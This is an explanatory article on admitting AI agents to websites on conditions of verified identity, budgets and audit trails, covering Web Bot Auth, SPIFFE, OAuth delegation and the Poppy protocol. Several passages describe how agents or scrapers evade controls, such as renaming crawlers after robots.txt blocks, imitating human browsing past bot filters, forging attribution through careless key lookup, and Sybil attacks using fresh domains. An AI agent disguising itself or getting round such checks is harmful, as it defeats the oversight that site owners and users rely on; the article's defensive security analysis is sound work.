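# Conditional admission for AI agents: identity, budgets and audit trails as the price of access

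## What does it mean to admit a machine on conditions?

Conditional admission means letting a software agent into a website or computer system only if it meets certain requirements. It must have an identity that others can verify, stay within a limit on the resources it uses, and leave a record that others can check afterwards. Security engineers, payment companies and AI governance researchers have all proposed versions of this idea, but the term is not settled, and most of them use other names, such as "agent infrastructure" or "know your agent".

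An AI agent here means software built on an AI model that pursues a task by acting in other systems, for example by browsing, filling in forms, calling other programs or making payments. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its operator is the company or person that runs it and sends out its requests. The site is the website, programming interface or internal system that receives these requests.

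Suppose Ana wants a rail ticket and will pay at most 120 euros. She gives the job to an agent that a company runs on its own servers. Ana is the principal, the company is the operator, and the railway's booking service is the site. When the agent's request arrives, the site (or a firm working for it) has to make an admission check, which is a decision to allow, limit or refuse the request. The request is a small packet of data from a data centre, and it need not show which company sent it, whether Ana exists, or whether she agreed to 120 euros or 1,200.

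Large companies currently treat outside AI agents in opposite ways. According to Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*, Amazon has cut off Muse, Meta's personal agent, and United Airlines forbids outside agents from booking flights, while Walmart plans to let Muse shop within limits it sets.

### How much traffic is automated

Cloudflare, a company that relays and screens traffic for roughly a fifth of the web, publishes the most widely cited measurements of bot traffic. Its systems label each request as automated or human based on how the visitor behaves. By that count, bots made 35.49 percent of all web requests between July and September 2026, up from 30.13 percent a year before, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which compiles Cloudflare's data. The figure is provisional because the share jumped on a single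 day in late September in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and TechnologyChecker suspects a change in labelling rather than in traffic.

A larger figure is better known. In June 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had overtaken people and now made 57.4 percent of requests for web pages, a figure that Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026) still repeated in November. This is compatible with the smaller figure because the two count different things. Prince's figure comes from a public dashboard, Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview*, and covers only requests for HTML pages, the text documents at the core of a website. A person's browser follows up each page with many more requests for images, styling and scripts. Many bots never fetch those, so counting only pages raises the bots' share. Weiss, Albertson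 and Lanfear leave out this restriction to HTML pages in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, where they write on Cloudflare's own blog that more than half of all internet traffic is now non-human. The company's wider count does not support that claim.

It is also doubtful that June was the first crossover. According to TechRadar's *Cloudflare report reveals global internet internet traffic grew 19% in 2025* (2025), non-AI bots already made half of all page requests in 2025, more than people did. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) puts automated traffic at over 53 percent for 2025, but Imperva is a security firm that measures traffic to the applications it defends, where bots are concentrated. Cloudflare and Imperva both sell bot controls. HWSW's Hungarian news report *Cloudflare* relays security specialist Davi Ottenheimer's objection that Cloudflare publicises a subset of its data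 that does not represent internet traffic as a whole.

None of these figures is a count of agents like Ana's, because "automated" includes search engines, scrapers that collect training data, monitoring tools and fraud. Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) reports that DataDome, a bot-detection firm, recorded nearly 25 billion requests from AI companies' bots and agents in the third quarter of 2026. Agent-controlled browsers accounted for only 58.2 million requests in September, up from 12.5 million in August. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) puts autonomous agents at under 1 percent of transactions over the Black Friday and Cyber Monday sales. The case for conditional admission therefore rests less on the number of agents than on what they do once admitted.

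### Who is asking, and what they may do

Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorisation, which establishes what they may do. A paper rail ticket provides authorisation without authentication, since whoever holds it may board. Conversely, the booking service may know for certain which company runs Ana's agent but not know whether that company may spend her money.

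Machines usually authenticate each other with public-key signatures. The operator's software generates a pair of linked keys, keeps one secret (the private key) and publishes the other (the public key). To sign a request, it computes a short string, the signature, from the request and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the request, and the check succeeds only if the matching private key signed exactly that request. If someone changes 120 euros to 1,200 in the signed text in transit, the check fails. Deriving the private key from the public one would take an impractical amount of computing.

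A valid signature shows only that somebody who held the private key signed the data. That person may be dishonest or may have stolen the key. The signature doesn't identify the holder unless a list that the site trusts ties the public key to a company. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, applies signatures of this kind to web requests.

Sites commonly authorise software with an access token, a string that the site, or a service it relies on, issues after checking that the recipient is entitled to it. The software presents the token with each request. If Ana gave the agent her password instead, the booking service could not tell the agent from Ana, and the agent could do everything she can. A token can cover one kind of action and expire within the hour, and the site can cancel it without making her change her password. In the simplest designs, anyone who steals a token can use it,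 as with a paper ticket. Tokens can also carry delegation, a recorded grant of limited authority. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a delegated identity as one that rests on what a principal has authorised, with a chain leading back to a person or organisation that has legal standing.

### Why the older controls fail

Site owners have had ways of managing bots for thirty years, and each rests on an assumption that Ana's agent breaks.

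The oldest is robots.txt, a text file in which a site lists the parts that bots should leave alone. Compliance is voluntary. Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web’s Rules of Engagement*, notes that, according to the standard's documentation, the file is not a binding contract, and mentions reports that Anthropic and Perplexity renamed their scrapers after sites blocked the old names. Even operators who identify their bots may treat a visit on a user's behalf as outside the file's scope. Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents (Nov 2026)* (2026) warns that page fetches triggered by ChatGPT users may bypass robots.txt, and advises site owners not to rely on the file for access control. The operators have some justification, because Ana's agent is opening a page that her browser could have opened anyway.

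A second control reads the User-Agent header, a line in which the visiting software gives its own name. *Building an open Agentic Internet* (Galilee, Papper and Galloni) traces the term to the browser's role of acting for its user, a role that also fits an AI agent. But any program can write any name in the header. In Cloudflare data that TechnologyChecker drew in June 2026, 78.6 percent of bot traffic claimed to come from the Chrome browser, against 68.3 percent of human traffic. Some of those bot claims are false, but many agents do drive a real copy of Chrome, so the browser's name does not show whether a person or a program is clicking. Rules that allow or block bots by name therefore miss agents that use a regular browser, as Help Net Security points out.

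IP addresses, the numbers that route traffic across the internet, are harder to fake than a name, and several AI companies publish lists of the addresses they use. These lists help identify agents that run on the company's own machines, but not agents that run on a user's laptop, so Search Engine Journal marks requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on users' own devices as unverified. A whole office or thousands of mobile customers can also share one address, and a cloud provider may pass an address from one customer to the next. In a sample of Muse's traffic, 99.3 percent of requests came from cloud and content-delivery infrastructure, although their timing over the day matched people using the service. A site that trusts home connections and distrusts data centres would treat those people like scrapers.

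CAPTCHAs, the puzzles in which a visitor picks out traffic lights or ticks a box, fail in a more basic way because they test for a human, and in Ana's case no human is supposed to be there. The railway loses a sale if her agent fails the puzzle and mistakes the agent for a human if it passes. Srinivasan observes that AI systems now solve many of the image puzzles reliably. CAPTCHAs are still common, though. TechnologyChecker found Google's version, reCAPTCHA, on about 3.6 million of the 29.9 million live business domains it surveyed.

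Detection software that classifies visitors by their behaviour needs no puzzle, but it still tests whether the visitor is human, and it sometimes mistakes people for machines and machines for people. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites University of Bamberg research in which such systems misfired on real traffic, with "soft block" rates of 7 to 15 percent, and reports that agents that imitate human browsing routinely get past the filters. A better detector would not help the railway much. Even if it identified machines with more confidence, the railway would still not know whose machine it was dealing with or what Ana had allowed.

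### Three conditions that depend on one another

The proposals replace the test of whether a visitor is human with three tools, each modest by itself. Identity establishes who is responsible. A budget is an enforced limit on the money, requests, computation or actions an agent can use. An audit record shows what happened, when and under whose authority.

Identity checks alone don't control what an agent does. The railway knows which company runs Ana's agent, but the agent still buys a first-class ticket for 400 euros. Otsuka and colleagues explain that AI models can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. An agent can also cause trouble while working correctly. Thubron (2026), in *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet*, repeats Prince's example of a shopper who might look at five websites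 for a camera, while an agent doing the same errand might visit 5,000, and each of the agent's visits could carry a valid signature.

A budget without identity fails in a different way. A limit has to apply to someone or something, so an operator who can easily create new identities can use up one allowance and collect another under a new name. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. It is especially easy with AI agents because, as Otsuka and colleagues note, an operator can run many copies of the same model at once. Ana's 120 euros are better protected against this than the railway's server capacity, because her bank knows who she is and the railway may not.

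Records that don't identify an agent are of limited use to the people it harms. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes how a victim would have to trace a misbehaving agent that carries no identifier. The investigator secretly draws a random set of marker strings from a larger pool and plants them in content that the agent will read. She notes when the agent reads them, then asks each participating AI vendor to search its own logs for the markers within a narrow window around that time. This narrows millions of simultaneous sessions to a number that an abuse team can review, but it works only if the agent is still active and vendors are willing to search. An identifier attached to the original request would have made most of this work unnecessary.

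Conditional admission also needs an audit trail, because identity and a budget can't settle a dispute over what an agent was told to do. Suppose Ana's agent pays 118 euros for a train on the wrong day. The operator is known, and the agent stayed within its budget. Ana says she asked for Friday, the operator says she asked for Saturday, and the railway says it sold what the request specified. To settle the dispute, they would need a record that none of them could alter without the others noticing.

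### Where the idea comes from

An early statement is *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), in which the AI governance researcher Alan Chan and his co-authors assessed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier would show whether an AI agent was involved in an interaction, and which one. The researchers described identifiers as a generalisation of watermarks, the hidden marks that flag text or images as AI-made, because identifiers would also cover an agent's use of outside tools and services. For each measure, they compared versions that collect more or less data, and they discussed the risks that the measures could erode privacy and concentrate power.

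Chan developed the scheme in two further papers, each with a different group of co-authors. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposed giving an identifier to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, and making information about that instance available to those who deal with it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) broadened the scheme to include shared technical systems outside the agent that would attribute its actions to someone, shape its interactions, and detect and remedy harm.

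Spending limits have no heading of their own in the 2024 trio of measures, but they are more prominent in commercial proposals. Galilee and colleagues, writing for Cloudflare, imagine an agent that identifies itself cryptographically, arrives with a wallet and a budget that its user set once, and leaves a receipt for every paid interaction. This proposal includes all three conditions, but for a different purpose. Chan and his co-authors wanted society to be able to see what agents do, whereas Cloudflare wants sites to be able to serve and charge them, and it sells tools for doing so. Srinivasan's proposal is closer to law. It includes machine-readable rules, a cryptographic identity check, and an enforcement layer that compares the two and logs the outcome. A design for one of these purposes may serve another badly. For example, a receipt that is good enough for billing can contain far too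 little detail for an accident investigation.

### Three settings with different stakes

How much proof a site should demand depends on what an agent can reach.

One request to an open web page, such as the railway's public timetable, can do little harm. The harm comes from large numbers of requests, which burden the server and load advertising that no person sees. People have always been able to read such pages without giving a name, so requiring full identification would be a large change for a small gain, and limiting the rate of requests may matter more than anything else. A site that refuses all agents also turns away its own customers, as Galilee and colleagues point out.

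An agent with access to a person's account can spend money, change a booking or read an address, and a mistake may hurt Ana rather than the site. Agents already visit pages where this can happen. In DataDome's sample of Muse traffic, 8.9 percent of requests went to sensitive places such as login, payment, account-creation and shopping-cart pages, though forms of various kinds made up 81 percent of that group. For such requests, the site needs to know not only who operates the agent but also whom it acts for and what it has permission to do.

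Inside an organisation, agents may have access to databases, payroll or the software that runs the business, and a single error can spread across all of them. Organisations control both the agents and the systems they enter, but figures collected by Otsuka and colleagues suggest that many do not check their agents strictly. In one analysis of 27 million non-human identities, which include ordinary scripts and service accounts as well as agents, these outnumbered human identities by 144 to 1. Only 21.9 percent of organisations treat agents as having identities of their own, and 45.6 percent run them on shared API keys, which are secret strings used by several programs. When something goes wrong under a shared key, the log shows that the key was valid but not which program used it.

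## How does a machine prove which company runs it?

On the open web, the railway and the company behind Ana's agent may never have dealt with each other, so they have no shared key. The company could agree on a key with every site its agents visit, but Meunier and Major (2026) consider that impractical beyond a few partnerships, and less secure with each site that joins, in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the working draft of Web Bot Auth. Meunier, who works at Cloudflare, and Major, who works at Google, wanted a method that is simple for both sides and works without a prior relationship.

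Web Bot Auth builds on HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a standard from February 2024 that defines how software can sign chosen parts of a web request. The standard leaves open which parts to sign and how the recipient finds the right public key. Web Bot Auth specifies both for automated traffic.

### From key pair to signed request

The operator of Ana's agent first generates a key pair and keeps the private key on its own servers. It puts the public key in a directory, a short file that lists its current keys, at a fixed path on a domain it controls (`/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`). From then on its software signs every request that its agents send. When Ana's agent looks for trains on Friday 4 December, the request might look like this, with invented names, extra line breaks and shortened strings:

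```
GET /trains/lyon-paris?date=2026-12-04 HTTP/1.1
Host: booking.railway.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agents.operator.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796115600;expires=1796115660;
    keyid="poqkLGiy...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:jdq0SqOw...:
```

The first two lines would appear in any request. Signature-Agent gives the domain where the operator keeps its directory. Signature-Input lists what the signature covers: the method (GET, a request to read something), the authority (the railway's domain), the path (the part of the address before the question mark) and the Signature-Agent header. It then gives two times in seconds since 1970, here one minute apart. The keyid is a fingerprint of the public key, and the tag marks the signature as made for Web Bot Auth. The operator's software produces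 the last header by writing out the listed parts and their values as a short text and signing that text with the private key.

The railway's server then fetches the directory over an encrypted connection and picks the key whose fingerprint matches. It rebuilds the same text from the request and checks the signature against that text. The server keeps a copy of the directory so that it doesn't have to fetch it again for the same operator's next request. A network company that sits in front of the site can do this instead, using one copy for every site it serves.

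Meunier and Major distinguish three results. A request is verified if everything matches, invalid if the check fails, and unverified if the site couldn't complete the check, for instance because it couldn't reach the directory. They advise sites not to treat unverified requests as hostile, since an operator's server may be down. A site can also refuse an unsigned request and ask the sender to try again with a signature.

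Fetching a file from an address that a stranger supplies has risks. An attacker could name an address inside the railway's private network, or a directory so large that it ties up the server. The draft therefore recommends that servers refuse private addresses and cap the size and duration of each fetch.

### What an impostor can still copy

The main advantage of signatures over the older controls is that only a holder of the private key can produce one that matches the operator's directory. Anyone can copy the operator's address into a Signature-Agent header, as easily as they can copy a browser's name.

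An impostor who obtains a complete signed request can copy that too, but the fields covered by the signature determine how useful the copy is. Because the signature covers the railway's domain, a dishonest airline site cannot pass a request from Ana's agent to the railway as its own. The expiry time limits replay, the sending of the same signed request again. Meunier and Major recommend that a signature last no more than 24 hours. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare suggests roughly a minute because it does not check whether it has seen a signature before. A stricter site can demand a nonce, a random value that the sender may use only once, but must then remember every nonce until it expires. The September 2026 draft lets each site decide whether to require one.

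The required minimum is rather weak. An operator may sign only the site's domain and the Signature-Agent header, and that signature is valid for any page, method or content on the site until it expires. Someone who found a signed timetable request in a leaked server log could attach its headers to a booking request. The sample above is safer because its signature also covers the method and path. It still doesn't cover the date, which comes after the question mark in the address, so a proxy could change Friday to Saturday without invalidating the signature. The operator can prevent this by signing the date parameter or the full address, although a signature over the full address fails if an intermediary reorders the parameters.

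Purchases expose a larger gap, because none of the standard components covers the body of the request, where Ana's agent would normally send the price and passenger details. To cover the body, the operator has to compute a digest (a short fingerprint of it), send the digest in a separate header and sign that header. Meunier and Major made this optional because most automated traffic only reads pages, and a digest would force agents to hold content in memory that they would otherwise stream. That choice is sensible for crawlers but a poor default for shopping, because if the operator signs only the minimum, a compromised proxy could raise the price in the body from 120 euros to 1,200 and the signature would still pass.

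### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature ties the covered parts of the request to a key that the operator's domain published, because the site fetched the directory from that domain over an encrypted connection. Meunier and Major state that the signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request.

So the protocol identifies a domain but not the company behind it. Anyone can register a domain, including one that resembles another company's name. For a large operator, a site can check the domain against other sources. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports, for example, that Google's documentation gives agent.bot.goog as the identity of its signed agent requests. For an operator it has never heard of, the railway has only a domain name, unless it relies on a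 network company's approval list.

Rented infrastructure makes it even harder to tell which company runs an agent. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore supplies cloud browsers to companies that build agents. Rijo reports that the service signs their traffic with its own key, and that Amazon plans to give each customer a separate one. Until then, the railway can tell that a request came through Amazon's service but not which customer sent it, and blocking the signer would block every customer. Web Bot Auth allows several signatures on one request, so the customer and the browser service could each add one. The service's signature would show that the browser forwarded a request signed by the customer, but not that the customer had authorised the browser to act.

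The signature also does not reveal which AI model is running, or whether any model is. An operator can use the same key for a language model, a simple script or an employee at a keyboard. It can also sign a header that names a model or states a purpose. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a standard format for operators to publish their identity, purpose, keys and expected request rate. The site then has firm evidence that the operator made these claims, which helps in a later dispute, but no evidence that they are true.

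The request does not identify Ana, and the designers intended this. They advise operators to use keys that stand for a company or a role, because a key tied to one person would let sites track her across the web. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) objects that sites can use the web's new identity layer for agents to learn who is making a request, but not to decide whether to allow it. When the domain is unfamiliar, even the claim that a site learns who is making the request is overstated.

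A site can also undermine the proof by checking signatures carelessly. An attacker could publish a key on his own domain and send the railway a signed request that truthfully names that domain, so that the railway's server stores his key. He then signs a second request with the same key but puts the address of Ana's operator in the Signature-Agent header. If the server looks up stored keys by fingerprint alone, it finds the attacker's key, accepts the signature and attributes the request to the operator. The operator cannot notice, because nobody fetched its directory. The draft therefore requires servers to look up keys by address and fingerprint together.

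### Stolen keys and fresh domains

A thief who copies the operator's private key can sign requests that pass every check. Once the operator finds out, it can delete the key from its directory and publish a new one, but each site will keep accepting the old key until its stored copy of the directory expires. The draft's sample directory lets sites keep a copy for a day. Web Bot Auth has no revocation, so the operator cannot warn sites any sooner.

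Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only remedy that acts faster. They work against a stolen signature, which expires within a minute if the operator set it to, but do much less against a stolen key, since the thief can keep signing new requests with new times. Storing the directory for less time would help more, but sites would have to fetch it more often and would depend more on its being reachable.

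Routine rotation, the regular replacement of keys before anyone steals them, works better. The operator publishes the new key next to the old one, switches over, and then removes the old one. Access continues without interruption because sites identify the operator by the address of its directory rather than by the key. The draft also calls for separate keys for separate agents, which limits what a thief gains by stealing one. It bans signatures based on a shared secret, because every site that could check such a signature could also forge one.

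A site can log, slow down or block traffic by this address, much as it does with IP addresses today. A blocked operator can buy another domain for a few euros, publish a new directory and return unrecognised. The protocol does not prevent this kind of Sybil attack, and Meunier and Major do not claim that it does. They designed it for honest operators that want sites to recognise them.

A list of blocked signers is therefore of little use by itself. Signing starts to matter when a site gives known operators something strangers don't get, such as a higher request limit, because an operator then loses that benefit if it abandons its domain. This puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, because they start with the same standing as an offender that has just switched domains.

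By default, each domain has exactly one directory. The draft also lets an operator point to a key file at another path, and each path then counts as a separate identity. A site that sets limits per address, without grouping addresses by domain, would therefore give the operator a new allowance for every key file it uploads.

### Why organisations treat agents as workloads

The problem of identifying strangers doesn't arise inside an organisation, because the same people run the agents, the systems they enter and the service that issues credentials. Many organisations use SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for giving each running program (or "workload") an identity. The railway's refund agent, for example, might be named `spiffe://railway.example/agents/refunds`. The railway's server issues the agent a short-lived document, usually a certificate, that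 ties this name to a key pair.

The agent gets this document without presenting a password or any other credential. SPIRE, the standard's reference implementation, runs a helper program on every machine, and each helper first proves to a central server which machine it is on. When the refund agent starts, it requests an identity from the local helper. The helper checks with the operating system or container platform for details about the process, such as which system account it runs under and which software image it came from. If these details match an entry that administrators registered earlier, the helper gives the agent the document, a certificate signed by the central server. By default the certificate lasts an hour, and the helper replaces it before it expires. When the agent connects to the payments database, each side checks the other's certificate.

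Ordinary user accounts work badly for agents because they assume a person who can remember a password, confirm a login on a phone, and eventually leave the company. Forty copies of the refund agent may be running at ten o'clock and none at eleven. To give each copy an account, the railway would have to store passwords where the agents could read them, which recreates the weakness of shared API keys. If an agent used an employee's account instead, the log would show her approving refunds she never saw. A workload identity lets the railway see which program acted, and a stolen certificate soon becomes useless because the server stops renewing it.

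The check is still an imperfect fit for agents. If you know which program a conventional service runs, you can largely predict what it will do. An agent's behaviour also depends on its model, its instructions and whatever it has just read, and the helper inspects none of these. If an outside company hosts the model, the check covers only the program that calls it. All forty copies also normally carry the same name, even if they work for forty different employees, so the railway needs a separate record of delegation to tell their errands apart.

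SPIFFE could in principle work between companies too. Two organisations can exchange the public keys of their issuing servers and then accept each other's documents, but they have to arrange this in advance, which Web Bot Auth doesn't require. The two approaches may converge, since under the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* charter, the group behind Web Bot Auth is expected to coordinate with WIMSE, a group that works on workload identity across different systems.

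### An unfinished standard already in use

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's core standards, is still working on a way for a machine to prove which company runs it. Meunier (2025) announced the first two drafts to the IETF's HTTP group on 14 May 2025. The group history in IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* shows that the IETF approved a working group on 23 October 2025, with an authentication standard due for final review by the end of April 2026 and an operational guide by the end of August. The working group missed both deadlines. It adopted the signing protocol on 1 September, according to IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), and Rijo notes that it had no documents of its own until then.

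Important details were still changing in that version, which made the Signature-Agent header compulsory for the first time. The group has also been considering a different approach, anonymous authentication, in which a machine would show that it qualifies for access without revealing who runs it. The agenda that the IETF (2026) published for its July meeting gave 40 minutes to signing and 40 to anonymous authentication.

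Companies began using signatures before the standard was finished. Cloudflare started accepting them in its programme for verified bots on 1 July 2025, the same day it opened a private test of charging crawlers for access. Rijo points out that the timing was deliberate, since a site can't bill a crawler it can't identify. Cloudflare requires operators to register their directories before it counts their traffic as verified. Akamai, another company that relays traffic for websites, also checks signatures on its network. According to Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication*, its customers then decide whether to allow, delay, challenge or block a verified bot. Vercel, Shopify and Stytch have also added support for signatures.

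A site does not have to use any of these companies. The August version of Meunier and Major's draft lists free add-ons for the common web server programs Apache and Caddy, and signing tools in several programming languages.

Few companies sign their agents' requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, as does Amazon's browser service. Google signs some of the requests from Google-Agent, which opens pages on a user's instruction. Although a Google engineer is an author of the protocol's draft, the company calls its use of the protocol experimental. Search Engine Journal reports that Google advises sites to keep IP addresses and the related domain-name checks as their main method for now and to treat signatures as a supplement.

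*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, found only one that signed its requests, ChatGPT agent. Six of the 30 used browser names like Chrome's and home or local network addresses, which make their traffic look like a person's. The survey came out before Google published its verification guidance in May 2026, so the count has probably risen. It also counts products, not requests, and one popular agent could account for much of the traffic. No public figure seems to exist for the share of agent traffic that is signed. Google refers only to "a subset", and Meunier and Major write that most web requests are unsigned, which is unsurprising because people's browsers don't sign theirs either.

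The share may stay low for agents that run on people's own devices. If the operator put its private key into every copy of the software, any user could extract it and sign as the operator. If each copy made its own key, Ana's key would become the personal tracking tag that the designers want to avoid. The operator could instead sign each request remotely, but its servers would have to receive the details of everything the agent does on her laptop.

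Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, expects both kinds of agent to arrive together. Some will sign their requests from the cloud, while others will work inside the customer's own browser and may look exactly like the customer. His checklist for incoming agents starts with the rule "No signature, no entry". A railway can enforce this rule on an interface reserved for machines, but on its ordinary website the rule would shut out Ana as well as her agent. Loosemore therefore recommends controls on the action for the website, such as a spending cap and a fresh confirmation from the customer before anything irreversible.

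## How does a site learn whom an agent acts for and what it may do?

A signed request can show the railway which operator's domain it came from, but not whether Ana wants a ticket. The simplest workaround is for the agent to log in with Ana's password. According to Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026), the agent usually collects the customer's password and one-time code, signs in, and looks to the site like a human customer. Descope, an identity company that sells an alternative, calls this impersonation.

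The password hides the agent and lets it do everything Ana can do, though she only wants one ticket. A company that dislikes this can do little except block agents, as Amazon did with Muse. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase stopped outside agents from directly accessing customer accounts. The Personal Agent Protocol is an open standard led by Meta and Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. Its website describes the present situation as all or nothing.

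Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and shows that Ana has given it limited authority. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) lists three things a site should be able to verify: that the visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the actions it attempts. An agent that uses Ana's password hides the fact that it is an AI agent and leaves the site to guess which actions she has permitted.

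*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online login, also recommends replacing impersonation with delegation. The paper explains why this is harder for agents than for ordinary apps. When Ana presses "Buy" on a form, her click clearly records what she wants. An agent may have to infer from a forwarded email thread or a photo of an invoice both what the task is and how much authority she meant to give.

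### A token that names two parties

Most proposals start from OAuth, the family of standards that lets a person connect, say, a calendar app to her account without giving the app her password. Ana signs in on the railway's own page, sees what the agent is asking for and approves it. The railway's authorisation server then issues an access token to the operator. South and colleagues think delegating to an agent needn't be very different from connecting a calendar app, although agents need more care because they act with more autonomy.

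An extension called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), published in January 2020, makes the difference between Ana and her agent explicit. The operator's software sends the authorisation server two tokens. The subject token represents Ana, and the actor token represents the agent. The server checks both, applies the railway's own rules and issues a new token. Decoded, with invented names, it might look like this:

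```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.railway.example",
  "aud":   "https://booking.railway.example",
  "sub":   "customer-7731",
  "act":   { "sub": "https://agents.operator.example/travel" },
  "scope": "tickets:search tickets:buy",
  "exp":   1796119200
}
```

The first two lines give the issuer and the only service that should accept the token. The subject (`sub`) is Ana's customer number, and the actor (`act`) is the agent. The scope lists what the agent may do, and the token expires at 10:00 UTC on 1 December 2026, an hour after the agent started work. The server signs the whole token, so the agent can't add a permission. The booking service can apply different rules to Ana and to an agent acting for her, and can record both in its log.

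Token exchange doesn't guarantee delegation, however. The actor token is optional, and a server may issue a token that names only Ana, which is impersonation again. *The Agent Access Model*, a design paper by Silverlock published by Cloudflare, points out that the server's policy determines what it issues.

The scope in the example is also crude, because "tickets:buy" would let the agent buy a first-class ticket to anywhere. A further extension, Rich Authorization Requests, replaces such labels with structured details, which could include a route, a date and a maximum price. Descope uses it to let a shopping agent place orders but not access the customer's account settings or payment methods.

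A thief who copies the token could still use it until ten o'clock. To prevent this, the server can tie the token to a key that the agent's software holds, using a method called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). The software must then sign a short proof with that key for every request. Silverlock notes that this proof covers the method and address of the request but not its body or the parameters after the question mark. The proof therefore leaves out the date and price of Ana's ticket, as does a minimal Web Bot Auth signature, which has nearly the same gap.

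### The credential for Ana's ticket

South and colleagues build on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, the login standard that runs on top of it. Their delegation credential contains the agent's identity and properties, the permissions with their restrictions, information about the user, and cryptographic signatures. For Ana's errand, a readable version might be:

```
DELEGATION CREDENTIAL
Granted by:   Ana, customer 7731 at railway.example
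Granted to:   travel agent, instance 58c2,
              run by agents.operator.example
Properties:   AI agent; reads text, cannot read images
May:          search for trains; buy one ticket
Only for:     Lyon to Paris, Friday 4 December 2026
Limit:        120 euros in total
May not:      change account details or other bookings
Valid:        1 December 2026, 09:00 to 18:00 UTC
Cancelled?    check at login.railway.example/status
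Signature:    made with a key tied to Ana's identity
```

In this framework the user issues the credential, which needs a cryptographic link to her digital identity. South and colleagues allow for several kinds of link, from an ordinary email account to a stronger digital identity or, inside an organisation, a staff account. Few people manage their own signing keys, so a wallet app on Ana's phone or the service where she logs in would probably sign after she approves. The railway then has to trust that this app or service really asked her. If the agent's operator signs instead, the railway has evidence only that the operator claims Ana agreed, which is much weaker in a dispute with that operator.

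The railway first verifies the credential's signature with a key from a signer it trusts. It then makes the agent prove that it is the one named in the credential, for example with DPoP, because otherwise anyone who found the credential in a log could present it. Finally, it compares the request with the permissions, the limit and the dates, and checks whether Ana has cancelled the credential. The railway's own rules still apply, since Ana can't pass on a right she doesn't have.

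The line about properties can tell a site about an agent's limitations. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The agent reads only text, but the patient's file includes a specialist's video assessment. The agent produces a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat that the agent did not use all the information. If the credential had stated the limitation, the portal could have asked for a human to review the video. However, the signature check would not detect a false statement about an agent's abilities.

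Even a perfect check can't show that the agent understood Ana. Suppose she types "Friday", her software fills in Saturday, and she approves without reading. The railway will then sell her a Saturday ticket under a valid credential. The same risk arises in another part of the proposal, where software translates a person's plain-language instructions into access rules. *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, a position paper that makes the same case, stresses that this translation should be transparent. Still, the railway can enforce a written rule itself, whereas a model may misread an instruction in its prompt, or an attacker may get the model to ignore it.

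Some products already come close to parts of this design. x401, a protocol from the identity company Proof, lets a site ask for evidence that a verified person approved one specific action. According to Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows*, the agent shows the user the terms, the user approves them with a biometric check, and a hardware-protected key signs the result for the site to verify.

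The Personal Agent Protocol (Poppy) has more commercial support, but the user specifies less. Its website describes a hotel that lets any agent search for rooms, shows reservations once the customer has signed in, and takes a booking only with her approval. The customer signs in on the company's own page and chooses whether her agent may view her account, make changes, or both. *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), from the independent tracker poppy.md, noted in October that the first draft offered only read-only or write access and postponed finer limits. Ana could therefore let the agent buy a ticket, but Poppy gave her no standard way to limit the price to 120 euros.

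Fullstory's *Agent Identification Is a Stopgap. Agent Experience Is the Work* reports that version 1.0 came out on 13 November, that Muse looks for Poppy on every site it visits, and that Shopify has enabled Poppy for every merchant. Support for 1.0 was less widespread than this suggests. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026) reports that three Shopify shops and the financial company Mercury still published files for version 0.4 when checked on 17 November. The two versions are incompatible, so an agent that supports only 1.0 couldn't use those files. Signed approvals, which would give a company evidence of what the customer agreed to, are still on the roadmap.

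The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, is also developing an Open Delegation & Identity Standard that connects the principal, the authority it has granted and the specific agent instance. In *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), poppy.md lists another consent protocol, PACT, launched on the same day as Poppy, and expects some of the many agent protocols to merge or fall out of use. Until they do, a site may have to support several, or pay a company like Descope to do it.

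### When one agent hires another

Ana's agent might pass the search to an agent that specialises in fares, which might then call a third agent to read one timetable. At each step the site could lose track of whom the work is for. South's white paper lists this "recursive delegation" as an unsolved problem, because existing systems have no clear mechanism for reducing authority with each handoff.

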